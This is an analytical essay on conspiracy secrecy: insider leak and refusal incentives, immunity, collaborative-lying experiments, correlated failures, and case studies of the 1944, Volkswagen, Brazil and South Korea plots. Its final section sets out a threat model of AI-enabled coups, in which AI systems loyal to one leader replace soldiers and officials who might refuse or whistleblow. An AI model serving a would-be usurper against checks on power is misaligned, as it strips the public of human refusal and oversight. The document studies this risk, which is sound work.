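The punishment of the original whistleblower doesn't appear in the formula, so Ercole concludes that protecting whistleblowers from dismissal may lead to more reports without leading managers to accept more of them. The argument is sound about the witnesses' own risk, but the claim of no effect is too strong. Protection might change who comes forward and therefore how much managers trust reports, but the model treats that trust as fixed. A law could also protect witnesses directly, which would reduce Δ.

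No estimates support the model, and one of its illustrations, the Countess of Chester Hospital, fits rather badly. Executives there made consultants who had raised the alarm about deaths among newborn babies apologise in writing to the nurse they had reported. Several senior colleagues had already spoken up, so the obstacle seems to have been the executives more than a lack of support. In a plot, doubters who have taken part may need protection for themselves before they will confirm someone else's account.

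### Hiding which insider reported

Where one report is enough, only one person needs protection, but the authorities can expose an informant just by responding. Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel analyse this problem in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*. A wrongdoer threatens to punish a potential informant if the authorities intervene. If the authorities intervene only after a report, the wrongdoer can tell from the intervention that someone talked. The threat can therefore silence the informant, and authorities who respond too readily to reports may receive none.

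Some randomness in the authorities' response makes the threat less precise. Suppose there is one potential informant, with a 10% chance of having made a report. If the authorities investigate 60% of the groups they hear about and 20% of the others, a leader who sees an investigation should put the chance of a report at only 25%. A leader who punished the suspect after every investigation would punish an innocent person three times out of four. Reporting would also raise the informant's risk of punishment by only 40 percentage points, instead of 100.

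This protection requires the authorities to ignore four reports in ten, a serious drawback when a report might be the only warning of a coup. They could keep some of the protection while investigating every report if they also inspected 20% of the groups that nobody has reported. After an inspection, the leader should then put the chance that someone reported the group at about 36%. The informant's added risk would be 80 percentage points, twice as much as under the more random policy.

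## Shared guilt and shared rewards

Insiders may have reason to keep quiet even if nobody threatens them. Someone who has helped with a plot could go to prison if it comes out and could become rich or powerful if it succeeds. The other participants are in much the same position, so news that makes one of them reconsider is likely to make the rest reconsider too.

### One insider's choice

Suppose an insider gains R if the plot succeeds and loses F if punished after exposure. Let c be the expected harm from retaliation for speaking, minus any satisfaction from doing the right thing. For someone with a strong conscience, c can be negative. Let x be the chance that the plot is exposed even if this insider stays silent, and assume that a leak always exposes it. The last two columns use R = 10, F = 10 and c = 4.

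| Choice | Payoff | If x is 50% | If x is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | (1 − x)R − xF | 0 | −6 |
| Leak with immunity | −c | −4 | −4 |
| Leak without immunity | −c − F | −14 | −14 |

With immunity, leaking is better than silence if

x > (R + c)/(R + F)

which is 70% in this example. Without immunity, the condition is

x > 1 + c/(R + F)

No probability can exceed 1, so unless c is negative, an insider without immunity never gains by talking, even if they are certain that somebody else will talk.

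Someone who has only heard about a plot may have committed no crime, in which case they can report it without risking prosecution. Taking part removes that protection. UNAFEI, a United Nations institute that trains criminal justice officials, describes fear of retaliation and fear of prosecution as the two main deterrents to cooperating with the police. It explains that the American Mafia built the fear of prosecution into its conditions for full membership.

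Harsher punishment makes insiders more willing to talk if they have immunity and less willing if they don't. If F doubles to 20, an insider with immunity needs only a 47% chance of exposure to prefer talking, down from 70%. Without immunity, an insider whose conscience makes c equal to −6 would need an 80% chance, up from 70%.

Most of these terms are common to the whole group. The same law sets F for everyone who did similar things, x is roughly the same for all, and R rises and falls for everyone together if each holds a share of the prize, as employees with company stock do. Conscience varies more from person to person. Suppose twenty insiders could all get immunity and their values of c are spread evenly from 0 to 8. None of them wants to talk when x is 40%, but half do if an investigation raises x to 70%, even though their personal costs are unrelated.

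### Pairs who profit from the same lie

Weisel and Shalvi (2015), in *The collaborative roots of corruption*, tested whether a shared reward makes people more willing to cheat together. In each pair, player A rolled a die in private and reported the number. Player B saw A's report, then rolled another die and reported a number. If the reports matched, each player earned that number in euros; otherwise, neither earned anything. Each pair played 20 rounds, and nobody could check the reports against the dice.

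In some pairs, Weisel and Shalvi changed B's reward and left A's alone. They also had some people roll both dice themselves.

| Reward | Average matches in 20 rounds |
|---|---|
| Any, if everyone is honest | 3.3 |
| Both players earn the matching number | 16.3 |
| B earns 6 euros for any match | 15.3 |
| B earns 1 euro for any match | 12.2 |
| B earns 1 euro, match or no match | 8.3 |
| One person rolls twice and earns the matching number | 11.0 |

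Pairs with equal rewards reported matches in 81.5% of rounds, compared with 55% for people playing alone. Even B players with nothing to gain reported more than twice as many matches as honest reporting would produce, so some of them lied purely for their partner's benefit.

Changing A's reward had almost the same effects, although B alone decided whether the reports matched. B players may have been less willing to lie when their partner gained less from it. But A players whose pay didn't depend on the number had no reason to inflate it, so B would have had less to gain from a match.

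Partners also tended to cheat to the same degree. Among pairs with equal rewards, five A players reported a six in every round, and all five of their partners reported a match every time. Only five of the other 15 B players did so. When Weisel and Shalvi repeated the experiment in Britain, five of the seven B players whose partners always reported a six reported a match every time, compared with seven of the other 33.

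Larger samples show a weaker version of this pattern. *Collaborative Dishonesty* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021) combined data from 123 experimental treatments and 10,923 participants. In 32 treatments that used the dice game with equal rewards, second players reported matches in 52% of rounds on average. About 18% of first players reported a six every time, and 68% of their partners matched them in every round, compared with 26% of other second players.

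These figures imply a correlation of about 0.34 between one player's decision to cheat in every round and the other's. Some of it probably comes from differences between the experiments, since conditions that tempted one player would have tempted the other. In one study, the experimenters also deliberately paired rule-breakers with each other. Still, most players were strangers whom nobody had screened for loyalty, so sharing a reward and seeing each other's behaviour seem to be enough to produce some correlation.

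The evidence that equal shares matter is less consistent. In the studies that Leib and colleagues analysed, groups with unequal rewards took about ten percentage points less of the possible gain from lying, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### From dice to grave secrets

The dice game provides evidence about R but very little about F or c. Leib and colleagues left out experiments that punished lying, and in the dice game neither player could report the other. The lies were also over within an hour, whereas a plotter may have to keep a secret for years.

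Two of their results suggest that laboratory experiments exaggerate how readily people cheat together. In laboratories, groups took 47% of the possible gain from lying, compared with 13% in studies done elsewhere. They also lied less when the money came from a charity or from other participants instead of the experimenter's budget. A coup has many victims, so some insiders may find it harder to excuse than a false dice report.

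Leib and colleagues cite several studies in which people who cheated at such tasks were also more likely to break rules in everyday life. Long acquaintance may also strengthen the effect. *Dishonesty as a signal of trustworthiness* describes an experiment by Klaus Abbink in which people with a fixed partner engaged in more bribery than people who met a new partner each round. However, *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* reports seven studies in which commitment to a partner had no significant effect on lying, while an oath to be honest reduced it.

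The averages are uncertain. Data Colada, a blog that scrutinises behavioural research, argued that an earlier meta-analysis of lying had combined studies too different to compare. The studies of group lying also differ greatly, and about 97% of the variation between treatments comes from something other than chance. The comparison between partners is less vulnerable to this objection because it uses a single game. It is reasonable to conclude that shared rewards can make people act alike, but not to use 0.34 as the correlation for a conspiracy.

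### Violence and kinship as hostages

Members of criminal groups face real punishment. In *Cooperation in criminal organizations*, Campana and Varese (2013) found, as mentioned earlier, that shared knowledge of violence predicted contact between members better than kinship did. They studied a Camorra clan based just outside Naples and a Russian mafia group that had moved to Rome in the mid-1990s. Italian police had tapped both groups' phones for several months.

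Campana and Varese turned the transcripts into tables of who was in contact with whom, who was related, and who had shared information about violent acts. The same person appears in many pairs, so an ordinary significance test would treat the pairs as more independent than they are. Campana and Varese therefore reshuffled the members' identities many times and checked how often chance alone produced an equally strong association. Washington Monthly describes the effect of violence as "fairly strong".

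They interpret violence and kinship as forms of hostage-taking. An article on the website of the RCMP, Canada's federal police, explains that someone who has committed violence is less likely to defect if others can report him for it, so his past crime serves as the hostage. However, the phone data measure how often members cooperated, not whether they would have kept quiet under arrest.

An offer of immunity should weaken the hold of shared violence more than the hold of kinship. If the state forgives a member's past violence, his colleagues can no longer use it against him. Immunity does much less for someone whose evidence would send a brother or a cousin to prison. Kinship could therefore be the stronger tie when the police offer a deal, even though it predicts everyday cooperation less well.

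### The mafia members who talked

Leib has suggested that organisations forgive whistleblowers for their own part in wrongdoing. Italy did something similar with the mafia, after prosecutors had struggled for decades to convict anyone. Acconcia, Immordino and colleagues (2013), in *Accomplice-Witness and Organized Crime*, describe a trial of 114 defendants in the late 1960s that produced only ten convictions. Another trial, of 64 defendants from the Sicilian town of Corleone, began in 1969 and ended with all of them acquitted. No mafia members were giving evidence at the time, and few other people would risk their lives to do so.

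In the 1980s, Tommaso Buscetta, a member of the Sicilian Mafia, described its leadership to the judge Giovanni Falcone. He and another member, Salvatore Contorno, supplied most of the crucial evidence for the Maxi Trial in Palermo, which ended in December 1987 with the conviction of 360 of its 474 defendants. Even so, only a few others followed Buscetta's example before 1991.

That year Italy adopted one measure to protect collaborators and another that allowed full or partial amnesty for mafia members whose information led to further prosecutions. Vigna (2005), the national anti-mafia prosecutor, writes in *The protection of witnesses and collaborators of justice* that protection could include a move to a secret location, living expenses, legal fees and, in exceptional cases, a new identity. Relatives could also receive protection.

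By December 1996, the state was protecting 1,214 collaborators and 5,747 family members of collaborators and other witnesses. The number of collaborators stayed between 1,028 and 1,110 from mid-1997 to the end of 2001, and was 970 at the end of 2004. These are the numbers under protection on particular dates, so the total who had ever cooperated was probably higher.

In the payoff comparison, protection lowered c and the amnesty removed some or all of F for those who confessed. Both changes applied to every member at once. However, the law may not have caused all of the increase. Acconcia and colleagues acknowledge that legislators might have acted just when many disgruntled members were ready to defect. Surveillance by accomplices usually protects a secret, but Vigna recalls that some mafiosi who had come to believe their accomplices were watching them were willing to turn to the state for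 safety.

Each confession could also make the next one more valuable. Italian courts may rely on an accomplice's testimony only if other evidence confirms it, and a second accomplice's account can provide that confirmation. Suppose a court has a 30% chance of convicting a boss on one member's account and a 90% chance if two accounts agree. The first confession adds 30 percentage points, and the second adds 60. The second account confirms the first only if the two are independent, so the rules Vigna describes restrict contact between collaborators and prevent those accusing the same person from sharing a lawyer.

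Later rules granted protection only for information that was important, for example because it was new, so members who waited too long could find they had little left to offer. Members also had to worry about what others would say about them. Acconcia and colleagues find that in a version of their model with two subordinates, each is more willing to talk because the other might.

Mafia members rarely came forward before they were under investigation, and several of the most powerful bosses, including Totò Riina and Bernardo Provenzano, never cooperated. The 'Ndrangheta, the Calabrian mafia, recruits mainly among blood relatives, and it accounted for only 95 of the 833 collaborators under protection in 2008. This fits the idea that immunity does little to overcome family loyalty. But prosecutors also describe corruption in Calabria as normal, which would make members less afraid of conviction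 and so less interested in a deal.

### When common punishment deters the first leak and when it starts a race

If nobody can get immunity and c is zero or more for every insider, common punishment keeps them all silent. If immunity is available, silence can last only while

x₀ < (R + c)/(R + F)

for the insider with the lowest c. Here x₀ is the chance that the plot comes out although every insider keeps quiet, perhaps because investigators discover it themselves. A race to confess can sustain itself if

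c < F

because an insider who is sure that someone else will talk loses F by waiting and only c by confessing.

Both conditions can hold at once. With R = 10, F = 10 and c = 4, they do whenever x₀ is below 70%, and the outcome then depends on what insiders expect of one another, as in the earlier examples of tipping. Suppose x₀ is 20%. An insider would confess if the chance that at least one colleague talks were above 62.5%. In a group of ten whose members decide independently, a chance of about 10% per colleague is enough to reach that level. In a group of fifty, 2% is enough. If the insider instead expects the colleagues either all to talk or all to stay silent, the chance that they talk must exceed 62.5%, so believing in the group's solidarity helps to keep insiders silent.

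Authorities can encourage insiders to confess quickly by giving immunity only to the first who does, as many do with members of price-fixing cartels. But if all N insiders race to confess and each has an equal chance of being first, racing is worthwhile for each of them only if c is less than F/N. With the same numbers, two insiders would race but three would not. When the threat of retaliation is serious, it can therefore be better to offer immunity to more than one person.

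Acconcia and colleagues point out that immunity also makes joining a criminal group less risky, so a boss can recruit people for lower pay. In their model, some amnesty is still worthwhile because the boss's added risk of conviction outweighs this saving.

Their model concerns crimes that members have already committed and been paid for, so R no longer affects the decision to talk. With R at zero, the example's threshold for confessing falls from 70% to 40%. Before a coup, the plotters can still hope to gain the reward, so a race to confess is more likely to begin after the attempt has failed. By then, a confession can help convict the plotters but comes too late as a warning.

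To get a warning in time, the authorities must either raise x₀, for instance through inspections, or rely on insiders with a strong conscience. If x₀ is 20% and R and F are both 10, an insider would speak first only if c were below −16 without immunity, or below −6 with it.

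## How strong the correlation is in practice

Creeds, fear and shared guilt all give insiders reasons to act alike, but none of the evidence on them measures ρ for a group of plotters. The value of 0.1 in the earlier examples was only an illustration, and neither Grimes nor the critics who answered him offer an estimate. Engineers have measured similar correlations in computer programs and reactor operators, where they can observe failures as they happen. The evidence on plots is mainly case histories, which are better for learning who refused and who reported than for estimating ρ.

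### What data would identify ρ

To estimate the correlation ρ, an investigator would need a list of many plots, including ones that never leaked. For each plot, the list would have to show how long it lasted, how many insiders it had and how many of those insiders leaked separately. An insider who talks only after reading about the plot in a newspaper shouldn't count as a separate leak, because the plot is already public by then.

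The average p comes from the total number of leaks, and ρ from how often two members of the same plot both leak. The chance that two given insiders both leak is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

If each insider has a 2% chance of leaking (p), the chance that two given colleagues both leak is 0.04% if they act independently and 0.24% if the correlation between them (ρ) is 0.1. A thousand plots of ten people contain 45,000 pairs of colleagues, so an investigator would expect about 18 pairs of leakers under independence and about 106 under correlation. With a hundred plots, the expected numbers would be about 2 and 11, and one or two plots with many leakers might account for most of the 11.

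Most known plots provide much less information. If the first leak ends a plot, nobody finds out how many others would have talked, and the record shows only whether the plot was exposed. A high average chance of leaking with strong correlation can then look the same as a low average chance with no correlation. Under the beta-binomial model, all three combinations in this table give a plot with ten insiders the same chance of being exposed in a year.

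| Average p | ρ | Exposure, 10 insiders | Exposure, 50 insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | 0 | 13% | 51% |
| 2% | 0.1 | 13% | 29% |
| 5% | 0.53 | 13% | 19% |

Data on plots of fifty would distinguish the combinations, but only if large plots resemble small ones in everything except size. They may not, because a leader who needs fifty people can't be as choosy as one who needs ten, and people in larger groups may be more likely to wait for somebody else to speak. Following plots over time raises a similar difficulty, because a yearly risk that falls as secrets age could mean that the plots most likely to leak have already been exposed, or that insiders grow more reliable with practice, as Ross supposes.

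The rarer leaks are, the more a small correlation matters and the harder it is to observe. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that when separately written programs hardly ever fail, experiments cannot justify assuming that they fail independently. The same applies to people. At Grimes's lowest p, 4.09 in a million, a correlation of 0.01 would make two given colleagues about 2,400 times as likely to leak in the same year as independence implies. An investigator watching a single pair would still have to wait about 24 million years, on average, to see both leak in the same year.

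Successful coups might be the most promising source of data, because the winners have less reason to hide who helped them. But their memoirs would probably exaggerate how many people had been loyal from the start, and the data would still omit plots that their members quietly abandoned.

### Programs that fail together

In safety-critical software, several teams sometimes write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. This protects against mistakes only if the versions rarely fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

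Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. They told the students not to discuss the work with one another, and accepted a version only after it passed 200 randomly generated tests. They then ran a million more tests on each version and checked the answers against a reference program.

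The versions were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the tests. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two tests, eight versions failed at once.

Contact between the students doesn't seem to explain this, because versions from different universities shared faults. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which goes wrong when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of 180 degrees as well as zero. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs. Programmers who never conferred made mistakes on the same hard parts of the problem, much as recruits who never meet can all get past the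 same defective loyalty test.

If the 27 versions are treated as interchangeable, their joint failures correspond to a ρ of about 0.02. At least two versions failed in ten times as many tests as independence predicts. At least one version failed in 16,461 tests, only about 13% below the roughly 18,800 that independence predicts. A correlation of this size would therefore do little to protect a secret shared by 27 people who leaked as rarely as these programs failed, but a defender who relied on two safeguards not failing together would badly underestimate the risk.

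Knight and Leveson caution that their result may not extend beyond the short program they used. Most of their programmers had less than a year's work experience, but the version by the most experienced real-time programmer also shared several faults with other versions. Supporters of multi-version programming attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it. They had claimed that the method may be less reliable than independence would imply, not that it was useless, and that more versions might make up the difference.

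### Dependence levels for human error

Many nuclear plant safety analysts estimate how much one human failure raises the chance of the next by using the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), from a 1983 handbook by Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann. The analyst judges how closely two tasks are related, for example in time and place, and picks one of five levels of dependence. Each level has a formula for calculating the chance of failing at the second task after failing at the first from q, the chance of failing at the second task taken alone.

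Suppose five people learn of a plot and each has an even chance of failing to report it. Applying the THERP formulas from one person to the next gives these results.

| Dependence | Chance of failure after a failure | With q = 0.5 | All five fail to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | q | 50% | 3% |
| Low | (1 + 19q)/20 | 52.5% | 4% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6q)/7 | 57% | 5% |
| High | (1 + q)/2 | 75% | 16% |
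| Complete | 1 | 100% | 50% |

Each formula adds to q a fixed fraction of the difference between 1 and q: one twentieth for low dependence, one seventh for moderate and one half for high. For two people with the same q, this fraction equals the correlation ρ. An analyst who chooses "moderate" therefore assumes a ρ of 0.14, and one who chooses "high" assumes 0.5.

The calculation for five people probably understates the chance that all of them fail to report if they share a common factor. In the THERP formulas, each person's chance of failing depends only on the failure immediately before, so the fifth person is no more likely to stay silent after four silences than after one. In a beta-binomial model with the same correlations, every earlier silence raises that chance. The probability that all five fail to report is then 8% under moderate dependence and 25% under high dependence, compared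 with 5% and 16% under THERP.

Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, find no documented technical basis for these levels and note that the handbook recommended revising them as data became available. Analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades. Herberger and Boring, of Idaho National Laboratory, object that the levels do not consistently span the range of possible dependence. There is no level between 0.14 and 0.5, for example, although the chance that all five people stay silent triples between those values.

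Yang and Park tried to replace the assumed values with measured ones. They used records of student operators starting up a simulated reactor and looked at how often a student who failed at one step also failed at a later one. Their estimates of dependence for the eight pairs of steps they list range from about 20% to 100%, and most are far above THERP's "moderate" level.

Yang and Park call the analysis preliminary, and the estimates are very rough. Each pair had between 12 and 16 trials, and a student failed at both steps in only one or two of them. One of the two estimates of 100% comes from a single student who failed twice. All eight pairs had at least one double failure, so the list may also favour high values. Even precise estimates would describe one person making two mistakes, not two people each deciding to keep a secret.

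### Four plots compared

Case histories can't give a value for ρ either, but they show how people behaved when a plot's leaders approached them or when they came across the plot at work.

| Plot | People involved | How long it stayed secret | Main ties | Refusers known to have warned outsiders in time | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, July 1944 | About 200 | Over a year | Family, regiment, class | None | The bomb failed to kill Hitler |
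| Volkswagen, 2006–2015 | At least 40 by the end | Nine years | Employer, shared guilt | None | Outside researchers tested the cars |
| Brazil, 2022 | 34 charged | About two months | Military careers, loyalty to the president | None | Police searches and a confession |
| South Korea, 2024 | Eight tried in the main case | Disputed | School and army ties | None | The president announced it |

On 20 July 1944 Colonel Claus von Stauffenberg left a bomb beside Adolf Hitler. Hitler survived, and the plotters' attempt to take control of Berlin failed that night. Historians often put the number involved at around 200, though far fewer knew about the bomb. Members of the group had been trying to kill Hitler since at least March 1943. Many were relatives, or officers who had served in the same regiments. Field Marshal Erich von Manstein refused to join when fellow officers sounded him out in 1943,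 but he didn't report them. General Friedrich Fromm, who commanded the reserve army, knew enough to expose the plot but kept quiet, then had Stauffenberg shot once the attempt had failed.

The Gestapo came closest to uncovering the plot when the plotters sought support outside their own circle. In June 1944 two Social Democrats in the plot, Julius Leber and Adolf Reichwein, met Communist leaders to seek wider support. An informer in the Communist group betrayed them, and the Gestapo arrested both men in early July. This fits the idea that outside recruits endanger a plot more than additional core members do, although it is only one incident.

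The long silence of these men could mean that they were exceptionally discreet or that their decisions to leak were correlated. If 200 insiders each had a 2% chance of leaking in a year and acted independently, the chance that all of them stayed silent that year would be less than 2%. With the same average and a ρ of 0.1, it would be about 56%. Their silence is strong evidence against the combination of independence and a 2% leak rate, but it doesn't show which of the two assumptions is wrong.

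Volkswagen's fraud lasted longer and had no political cause behind it. From 2006 its engineers designed software that recognised an emissions test and made diesel cars run cleanly only during the test. According to the statement of facts Volkswagen agreed with American prosecutors in 2017, some engineers objected in autumn 2006 and took the matter to a senior manager. He decided to go ahead and told those present, in substance, not to get caught. No regulator heard from the engineers who had objected.

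In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University published tests showing that Volkswagen cars had far higher emissions on the road than in the laboratory, and California's regulator began asking questions. The company misled the regulator for more than a year, until an employee explained the software responsible in August 2015, against instructions from management. About 40 employees deleted documents as exposure approached. Grimes's model leaves out discovery by outsiders, which came first in this case and seems to have prompted the employee's disclosure. In May 2025, a court in Braunschweig convicted four former managers and engineers of fraud.

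In Brazil, the people who refused had much more power. After losing the 2022 election, President Jair Bolsonaro talked to the heads of the army, navy and air force about a draft decree to overturn the result. The air force commander, Carlos de Almeida Baptista Junior, later testified that he and the army commander, Marco Antônio Freire Gomes, had refused to support it, while the navy commander had offered his support. By his account, Freire Gomes told Bolsonaro that he might have to arrest him, though Freire Gomes described the conversation more mildly. Bolsonaro never issued the decree.

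Two of the three service chiefs refused to take part, but none of the three reported the plot at the time. The two who refused described the meetings to investigators in early 2024, about fourteen months later. By then the police had found a draft decree at a former minister's home, and Bolsonaro's aide Mauro Cid had agreed to cooperate in return for a lighter sentence. A leak model that used the chiefs' refusal rate as its disclosure rate would have predicted almost certain exposure.

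The refusals mattered more than a leak might have, because the plan depended on the army. But refusal protects only against plots that depend on the person who refuses. If Bolsonaro could have gone ahead without those two commanders, their silence would have left everyone else without warning.

The fact that both commanders stayed silent is also weak evidence of how closely their decisions were linked. If each had an even chance of reporting, both would stay silent 25% of the time under independence and 37.5% of the time under THERP's high dependence. It would take many more such pairs to distinguish independence from high dependence.

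Brazil's Supreme Court had convicted 29 people by the end of 2025, and it sentenced Bolsonaro to 27 years and three months. A new law could shorten his sentence by changing the calculation for two of his crimes, and could move him to a less strict regime sooner (Martins, *Lei da Dosimetria*, 2026). On 5 December 2026, the court was one vote short of a majority for upholding that law (Brasil de Fato, *STF caminha para validar dosimetria e abre brecha para golpistas cumprirem penas*, 2026). Bolsonaro has also asked the court to annul his conviction, which the prosecutor-general opposes. As of mid-November, that request was awaiting the full court (VEJA, *Tudo o que se sabe sobre a revisão criminal de Jair Bolsonaro*, 2026).

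### South Korea and the warning from outside

President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024 and sent troops to South Korea's National Assembly. Lawmakers voted to end martial law, which lasted about six hours. The Korea Times' *Defense minister faces treason charges for proposing declaration of martial law* (2024) reported that week that many Cabinet members had apparently known nothing until the last minute.

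How long anyone kept the secret is still disputed. The trial court found that Yoon had planned martial law only two days ahead, while the special counsel prosecuting him dates the preparations to before October 2023, according to Financial News (2026). For ten insiders, two days of silence is 20 person-days, while fourteen months is nearly twelve person-years. If the prosecution is right, the same secret would be about 200 times more informative about the insiders' leak probability.

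A later ruling suggests that two days is too short. The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026) reports that on 4 December 2026 an appeals court found Yoon had approved drone flights into North Korea to create conditions for martial law. North Korea had complained about the drones in October 2024, so if the court is right, the idea was at least two months old when he declared martial law.

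No insider revealed the plan in that time, but outsiders guessed at it. On 21 August 2024 the opposition politician Kim Min-seok said he had good reason to believe that the government was preparing martial law. His party's main argument was that key posts had gone to men from the president's old high school, among them Kim Yong-hyun, the nominee for defence minister, and Yeo In-hyung, head of military counterintelligence. The party's leader, Lee Jae-myung, added that the government might arrest lawmakers to stop them voting martial law down.

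Hardly anyone believed the DPK's martial law claim. The Korea Times' *DPK's martial law claim backfires due to lack of evidence* (2024) reports that the ruling party's leader, Han Dong-hoon, asked for any evidence at all, and that some members of the opposition also criticised the claim. An earlier allegation about a martial law plan in 2017 had ended without an indictment, according to Shin Won-sik, the defence minister at the time. The DPK then weakened its case further by suggesting Armed Forces Day, 1 October, as a likely date. On 6 September it was still attacking what it called the "Chungam faction", named after the school, according to Asia Business Daily.

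The sceptics had a point, because presidents also give jobs to old schoolmates when they aren't planning anything. Suppose that one government in fifty is preparing martial law, that all such governments fill key posts with the president's old schoolmates, and that one in ten of the others does so out of ordinary favouritism. The appointments would then raise the chance of a plot from 2% to 17%, which would justify a closer look but not an accusation. Recruiting from one school may have made the insiders less likely to talk, but it also created a pattern that people could see without a leak.

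Prosecutors allege a second common factor. They say Yeo had his command review generals' appointments between March and September 2024 with martial law in mind. Yeo testified that Shin had ordered the document in question, according to Financial News (2026).

Shin's own conduct shows that a person can refuse to support a plan without reporting it. The indictment places him at a dinner on 29 March 2024 where Yoon allegedly discussed emergency powers with him, Kim Yong-hyun, Yeo and the head of the intelligence service. Shin disputed part of this account at an appeal hearing (Financial News, 2026). But Asia Business Daily's *Shin Won-sik* quotes him as testifying that Yoon had hinted at martial law twice, that he himself had clearly opposed it, and that only Kim Yong-hyun had supported it. He also said he had believed Yoon's assurance that it was only talk over drinks.

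In early September 2024, after those hints, Shin spoke in the Assembly and questioned the opposition's motives for raising the alarm. If he sincerely thought the idea was dead, he wasn't hiding a plot. But the effect was much the same as if he had been, because he was one of the few people who could have made the warning more credible, and he spoke against it.

Others learned of the plan piecemeal. Asia Business Daily's *Kwak Jonggeun* reports testimony by Kwak Jong-keun, who commanded the army's special forces, that Yoon had mentioned "emergency powers" at a dinner on 1 October. Hong Jang-won, deputy head of the intelligence service, says he heard the names of people to be arrested only on the night itself, and stopped writing them down because he thought the caller might be insane. His superior has questioned his account. The names he recalled include Lee Jae-myung and Han Dong-hoon, who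 had demanded evidence of the plan, according to Asia News Network's *Former South Korea deputy spy chief at center of 'politician arrest' note*.

On 19 February 2026 the Seoul Central District Court sentenced Yoon to life imprisonment for leading an insurrection. The court convicted him for using troops to stop the Assembly from functioning, not for declaring martial law itself, as Verfassungsblog's *The Price of Constitutional Subversion* (2026) explains. Kim Yong-hyun received 30 years, according to OPB's *Former South Korean President Yoon receives life sentence for imposing martial law* (2026). Prosecutors have asked the appeals court for the death penalty, and the court is due to rule on 26 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal* (2026).

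The ruling on the drone flights cut Yoon's sentence in that case from 30 years to 23, and Yeo's from 15 to 10. Yoon's seven-year sentence in another case is the only one to have reached the Supreme Court, which upheld it in July, according to ABC News' *S. Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026).

In all four cases, nobody who refused is known to have warned the authorities or the public in time. These plots are well known because they got so far, so this result is less striking than it would be in a random sample.

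### What coup datasets record

Political scientists have compiled lists of coups that could correct for this, but most were designed for other questions. The widely used dataset by Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne covers only overt attempts, so it leaves out plots that the authorities stopped in advance. The Cline Center at the University of Illinois does record coup conspiracies as a separate category.

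Patrick McGowan's count of coups and coup plots in sub-Saharan Africa between 1956 and 2001 gives an idea of how common early discovery might be. He found 80 successful coups, 108 failed attempts and 139 reported plots that never became attempts. If all 139 were real, the authorities uncovered about 43% of the known plots before anyone acted.

Governments sometimes invent plots to justify arresting their opponents. If half of the 139 reported plots were inventions, the share would fall to 27%. Plots that their members abandoned unnoticed would also lower it. If there were as many of those as there are events on McGowan's list, and all 139 reported plots were real, the share would be 21%. Some discoveries also came from surveillance or captured documents, not from insiders.

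Even so, these figures are hard to reconcile with Grimes's lowest p, which implies that small plots are almost never exposed. Coup plots seem to be exposed far more often, whether because plotters leak more or because governments watch their armies closely.

The counts can't be used to estimate ρ, because they don't include the number of insiders in each plot or the number who talked. Suppose that a typical plot had 20 insiders and a 43% chance of discovery, all of it from leaks. Each insider would have had a 2.8% chance of leaking over the life of the plot if insiders acted independently, and about a 5% chance if ρ was 0.1.

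## What AI changes about who must be recruited

Most of the people a coup needs have no special tie to its leader, and some may refuse to help, as Brazil's army commander did. If AI systems could do these people's work, the leader wouldn't have to ask them for help or trust them with the secret.

### The people a coup has needed

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar start by observing that even dictators depend on others. Soldiers supply force, officials carry out orders, and workers produce the wealth that pays for both. Leaders have had to win these people over, which has spread power through society. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that sufficiently capable AI would end this dependence, because a leader could replace people with AI systems loyal to one person.

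Robots and drones could replace soldiers, and AI systems could replace government officials, who can currently interpret an order loosely, refuse it or report it. In a company whose AI systems do the research, an executive could develop new weapons "without needing any human workers who might whistleblow". The argument assumes AI that outperforms the best human experts in fields such as weapons development and strategic planning. Replacing soldiers would also require robots that can do everything a soldier does.

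A leader who replaces people with AI avoids both leaks and refusals, and which matters more depends on the job. Engineers may work on a project for months, which gives them time to notice its purpose and leak it. Soldiers often learn of a coup only when they receive their orders, too late to warn anyone, so they protect the public mainly by refusing. Refusal can be a much larger obstacle than leaks. If a plan needs five particular people and each independently has an even chance of refusing, it can go ahead only about 3% of the time, even if none of them would ever talk. Leak models omit refusal, so they understate what a plotter would gain from replacing people.

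Leak estimates are also of little use when a leader acts openly. In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson describes a head of state who argues in public that military AI should obey the commander-in-chief, wins the argument, and later uses the AI to ignore every check on his power. No insider could expose this plan, because its main step is public. Leaks matter more when the plotters have to hide what they are building, as a company's executives probably would.

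### How much human work AI has taken over

AI companies offer the best evidence, since they use their own systems heavily and have begun to measure the results. According to Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026), Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026. The figure was below 1% in February, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. "Led" means that Claude could do most of a task from a general instruction while people only supervised. AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously. Anthropic based the estimate on about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and had Claude models rate them, so any bias the models have about their own contribution would affect the result.

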